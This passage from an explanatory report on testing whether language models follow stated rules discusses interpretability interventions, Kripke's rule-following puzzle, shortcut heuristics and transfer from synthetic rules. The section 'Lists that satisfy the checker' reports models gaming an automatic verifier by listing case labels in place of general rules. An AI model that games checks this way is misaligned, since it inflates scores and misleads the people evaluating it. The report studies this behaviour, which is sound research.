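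The danger grows as the search becomes more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports interchange accuracy above 80% in networks with random weights when the search could use non-linear combinations. Accuracy was nearly perfect in randomly initialized language models on the task of completing names. Those models had learned nothing, so much of the apparent structure must have come from the search itself.

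In the Alpaca study, the researchers ran their search on an untrained model of the same design. The search reached up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but fell to zero in the tests with new ranges and answer words. Alpaca's own subspaces kept working in those tests. In *Test, then Route*, a learned direction for the condition recovered 0.67 of the difference between runs, compared with 0.03 for a random direction. Its main finding about the condition is less exposed to this problem because it came from copying whole states, without training a subspace.

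### Larger models and written reasoning

Most of these experiments used models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, though Nikankin and colleagues also studied Llama 3 70B. Outside researchers can't patch models such as Claude or GPT without access to their internal states. Larger models may represent conditions differently, so finding a site in Gemma-3-4B is not evidence that they have one too.

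In these experiments, the model answers immediately, so researchers know roughly where to look. This is harder when a model writes out long reasoning first, because it may evaluate the condition in one sentence, check it in another and use it hundreds of tokens later. In examples examined by Sasaki and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking compared 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm by converting the first length to 45.97 mm, and chose correctly. For 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, it also converted the units, but wrote that the second length was tiny and the first "way larger".

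A tester could try a similar intervention on the model's written reasoning. If the model writes "820 is over 500", the tester could change this to "820 is not over 500" and let the model continue. A change from HOLD to SHIP would suggest that the written judgment affects the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the edited sentence, or may have corrected it later, so the tester would need to read the rest of the reasoning.

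## What a pass and a failure establish

A model could pass every test described so far and still break the stated rule on an input that nobody tried. Suppose it applies the HOLD/SHIP rule correctly up to a total of 40,000 and ships everything above that, perhaps because such totals were very rare in its training data. Tests with totals of 40,000 or less can't distinguish it from a model that follows the rule. The cut-off could also be 50,000 or 60,000, so any finite set of correct answers fits infinitely many rules, which philosophers call underdetermination.

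### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave a famous version of the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which sets out a puzzle he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A skeptic objects that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

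*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus.

The skeptic grants that your arithmetic and memory are perfect. The challenge, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, is to say what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus, not how you know you did. If you point to a general instruction you learned, the skeptic can reinterpret its words too. You might say instead that you are disposed to answer with the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives two objections to this reply. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before they die, so your dispositions also fit a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. People also make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry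 will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if dispositions determined what that person meant, 28 would be correct.

Philosophers still disagree about whether any fact refutes the skeptic. The tester of a HOLD/SHIP rule has an easier problem, because a program determines the right answer for every order, so the right answer doesn't depend on any fact about the model. The tester only needs to find out whether the model's answers will keep matching the program's.

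*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models and concludes that success on a finite benchmark does not establish that a model has acquired a rule. They argue that adding items unlike the training data doesn't change this, since it only makes the finite sample larger. This is correct as a point about proof, but it also holds for people, and we trust people to follow a rule after seeing them do so in a limited number of cases. It matters more which departures from the rule are likely.

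Models can score almost the same on ordinary test items and very differently on items that test for a shortcut. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on the MNLI sentence pairs 100 times, changing only random details of the training. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI items, but between 0% and 66.2% on HANS items that swap subject and object. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the copies that did well on such items and those that did badly lay in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

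### Reducing the number of rivals

Testers mostly write conflict items to rule out the heuristics they have thought of, so a test may not rule out others. Fact pairs and rule pairs also rule out many heuristics that nobody listed. The heuristics that can still pass both kinds of pairs use the right information but fail to use it correctly in some cases, such as above a certain total or with an unfamiliar kind of rule.

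A tester can generate a fresh rule for every item, with the threshold, fields and answer words chosen at random. The model can't have memorized the rule, and the tester no longer needs to list every rival procedure. If 299 randomly generated items produce no errors, the error rate over everything the generator can produce is probably below 1%, whatever procedure the model uses. This result doesn't cover rules the generator can't produce, so a model that fails only on numbers above 40,000 will pass if the generator stops at 10,000.

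Even a change in the range of numbers between training and test can lower a model's score. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models can follow kinds of instruction that they have not practiced. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on limits such as "at most 30 sentences", using numbers from a different range than the test's. It did consistently worse than models whose training had included the test's range.

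In their main experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues held out whole kinds of instruction. IFEval, the older benchmark, uses 25 kinds, and some models with only 2 billion parameters score above 80% on it. The researchers wrote 58 new kinds, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on them. The researchers attribute the gap to overfitting, but some of it may be due to difficulty, since they chose the new instructions to be challenging.

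Practice on some kinds of rule helps with others. Training on 29 further kinds, none of which appeared in the new test, helped raise an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 28.9% to 45.9%. *VerIF* (2025) similarly reports that training on five types of constraint improved performance on most of the types it left out. To predict how a model will handle an unfamiliar kind of rule, a tester should therefore try a few items from each of several unrelated kinds before adding hundreds of items of one kind.

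A sweep varies one quantity over a wide range to find where a model stops following the rule. Barman and colleagues gave models a written procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and made the numbers longer. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five digits and 39 with 35 digits, while Llama 3.1 70B went from 82 to none. Longer numbers also take more steps, so these results don't show whether the models switched to another method or just made more mistakes. HOLD/SHIP largely avoids this problem, because comparing 40 million with 500 takes hardly more work than comparing 4,000 with 500. But no sweep can rule out a rival that matches the rule throughout the tested range and differs only beyond it.

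Internal evidence can exclude rivals that give the same answers as the rule, but more than one algorithm can fit that evidence too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to report whether exactly one of two inputs was true. The network was small enough to check every group of neurons. Two different algorithms both matched its internal states perfectly when states were swapped between runs, and each matched in several places. Nobody can search a large language model this thoroughly, so a good match there may have rivals that no one has found. The match still narrows the possibilities, because a rival has to predict the effects of the interventions as well as the answers.

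### Training on the contrast

Developers who find that a model fails conflict items can add such items to its training. To try this, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new examples, about 8% of the size of MNLI, from the 30 templates used for HANS. They then retrained all four systems on MNLI and the new examples together. The systems did very well on HANS afterward, except that the one with no access to word order still failed where word order mattered. BERT's score on MNLI hardly changed (84.1% before, 84.4% after), but two of the weaker systems lost 3 and 6 points.

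To check whether the systems had only memorized the templates, the researchers left some out of the training and tested on those. BERT handled withheld sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably", but it scored 0% on withheld passives where the correct answer was "entailment". The training still contained many passives where the answer was "non-entailment", so the added examples, which had removed one shortcut, had probably taught BERT another, that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

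The extra training also helped BERT outside HANS. On a separate set of sentences comparing two things, such as a cat and a dog, with different vocabulary and often absurd content, it helped a great deal with short sentences and modestly with long ones. The results on passive sentences suggest that training examples need the same balance as test items, with each surface feature appearing equally often with each answer. They also show why a tester should keep some templates out of training. If a model has practiced on every template, passing them is little evidence of how it would handle a new one.

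### Lists that satisfy the checker

Training can also reward a model for passing a checker in a way the checker's designers did not intend. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a short logical rule that separated the two. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car." Some models instead labeled each train individually, writing the equivalent of "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound." A checker that only tests whether the answer labels the given trains correctly will accept this.

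The researchers' method, isomorphic perturbation testing, checks the same answer a second time after renaming all the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. They call an answer a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. The table covers the 250 hardest of the 1,000 tasks. Its last column is the sum of the other two columns, which is the score under the original check alone.

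| Model | Passed both checks | Shortcuts | Score from the ordinary checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The ordinary checker would have ranked GPT-5 nano, which almost never found a rule, well above GPT-5.

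Helff and colleagues link the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. None of the models they classed as trained without it produced a shortcut. But two of the three OLMo models trained with it produced none either, nearly three-quarters of all the shortcuts came from GPT-5 nano, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, rewarding one for passing the ordinary check and the other for passing the check with renamed trains. The copy trained on the ordinary check did equally well on both checks for the first 250 or so steps. Then its scores diverged, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The other copy showed almost no gap throughout.

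These models had to find a rule, which is a different task from following one. The experiment still illustrates underdetermination, since a list of cases is the least general "rule" that fits them. Renaming excludes only answers that depend on names. If the one eastbound train has a red car and the one westbound train has a blue car, "has a red car" and "has a car that isn't blue" both still fit after renaming. Another train whose only car is green would distinguish the two rules.

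### From synthetic rules to real policies

Most tests in this report use rules that a program can apply, but real policies contain undefined terms, and an exception may come pages after the clause it modifies. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* includes a small comparison of the two. After training on synthetic rules, its small model handled reworded versions of them almost perfectly, but it got only 50% on 36 short questions about real insurance documents, policies and contracts, the same as before that training. On the 29 harder questions that fit within the length limit, it went from 41% to 48%, a gain that chance could explain. The joint scorer, which reads the candidate together with the document, got 86% of the short questions right.

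The researchers then tried adding real text by continuing to train two copies of the model on 6,000 examples each. One copy kept the synthetic mixture, while for the other they replaced 40% of the synthetic rule examples with yes/no questions about real privacy policies. On contract questions from sources that neither copy had seen, the copy trained on privacy policies scored lower on both sets (78% against 87%, and 80% against 96%). Either the privacy policies or the reduction in synthetic examples could have caused the lower scores. The researchers ran the comparison once, with a single pair of subject areas.

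Synthetic training transferred better in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train four small models on generated puzzles, including questions about invented people such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" All four improved on real questions that require combining facts from several documents. For the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, training on the invented people raised scores by 56% to 131% of their original level. Training the models to imitate worked solutions improved their scores on the synthetic questions but not on the real ones. The decision model also learned from labeled examples, so the training method may partly explain its poor transfer. However, Kabra and colleagues did not test policies, and finding a chain of facts is a different skill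 from applying an exception.

A synthetic test can still help a company choose a model, and neither study shows otherwise. A model that can't apply "over 500 and not verified" is unlikely to manage a ten-page refund policy. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a model can manage the policy, so the company should also make fact pairs and rule pairs from its own documents, by changing one fact in a real case or one clause in the policy.

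### Two meanings of "following"

Some disagreements about whether a model follows a rule are about what "follow" means. On a behavioral view, a model follows a rule if its answers change with the condition as the rule requires. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) takes a similar view of language, treating rules as descriptions of consistencies in behavior and not as their source. On a computational view, the model must work out whether the condition holds and use the result to choose its answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives a reason to look for evidence of this process. It argues that observing regular patterns does not explain a system's behavior, so researchers have to intervene on the mechanism.

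The two views can score the same answers differently. Barman and colleagues asked for every step of the addition procedure as well as the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right but gave a correct sequence of steps for only 24 of them. The model already knew how to add and may have used its own method for the rest. All 90 answers count as successes if the instruction was to find the sum, but only 24 provide evidence of success if it was to use this procedure.

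On either view, a model can contain the right computation and still not follow the rule. The models that worked out that an atomic chess move was bad and then played it had evaluated the condition, but the result did not determine their move.

If a company with a HOLD/SHIP rule can test every possible input, the behavioral view is sufficient. With free-text notes and unlimited totals, the company also has to predict the model's answers to orders it hasn't tested. Evidence about how the model reaches its answers is then useful even to someone who cares only about behavior.

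### When a shortcut is good enough

A shortcut may be sensible. Asami and Sugawara (2024) argue in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* that it is too hasty to treat a model's use of heuristics as a flaw, because people use them too. Readers occasionally take "The professor bit the dog" to mean that the dog bit the professor. According to the theory of "good-enough" processing, shallow reading saves effort and rarely causes trouble, and people read more carefully when a task such as proofreading requires it.

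In one experiment, 304 English speakers read one, two or three statements and then answered a yes/no question about one of them. When the correct answer was "yes", accuracy stayed above 94% regardless of the number of statements. When the correct answer was "no", the question used the same words as the statement but reversed who did what, and accuracy fell from 87% with one statement to 67% with three. With more to remember, people seem to have retained the words but lost track of who did what, much like a system that relies on lexical overlap.

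A shortcut is a reasonable way to save effort if conflicts are rare and mistakes do little harm. A model that sorts newsletters by a few keywords may not need to do better. But people often write conditional rules because of the rare cases. In the shop where only 1% of orders call for HOLD, a model that ships everything is right 99% of the time but never holds the orders the rule was written to catch. How much harm a shortcut does depends on what happens in the conflict cases. Someone who puts the rule in the prompt is also asking the model to read carefully, as they would if they asked a person to proofread.

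### What a failure shows

One genuine error refutes the claim that a model always follows a rule, but it does not show that the model is unable to follow the rule. Seals and Shalin point out, about their own selection-task results, that failing one format of a task sets only a lower limit on what a model can do.

BERT failed on every HANS sentence that swapped the subject and object. McCoy and colleagues think it probably still had the information it needed, because earlier research had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects.

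To claim that a model can't follow a rule, a tester needs to see it fail under several wordings and answer formats, with room to reason and with worked examples, and preferably after some training on the task. Even then, the claim covers only the methods tried. A claim about reliability needs much less evidence. If a model wrongly holds 30% of verified customers' orders under the prompt a shop plans to use, and the tester has ruled out ambiguous wording and scoring faults, the shop has good reason not to use that model with that prompt. If a different prompt brings the figure down to 1%, the model was able to follow the rule all along. The shop should then test the new prompt on fresh orders, because it chose that prompt based on its results on the old ones.
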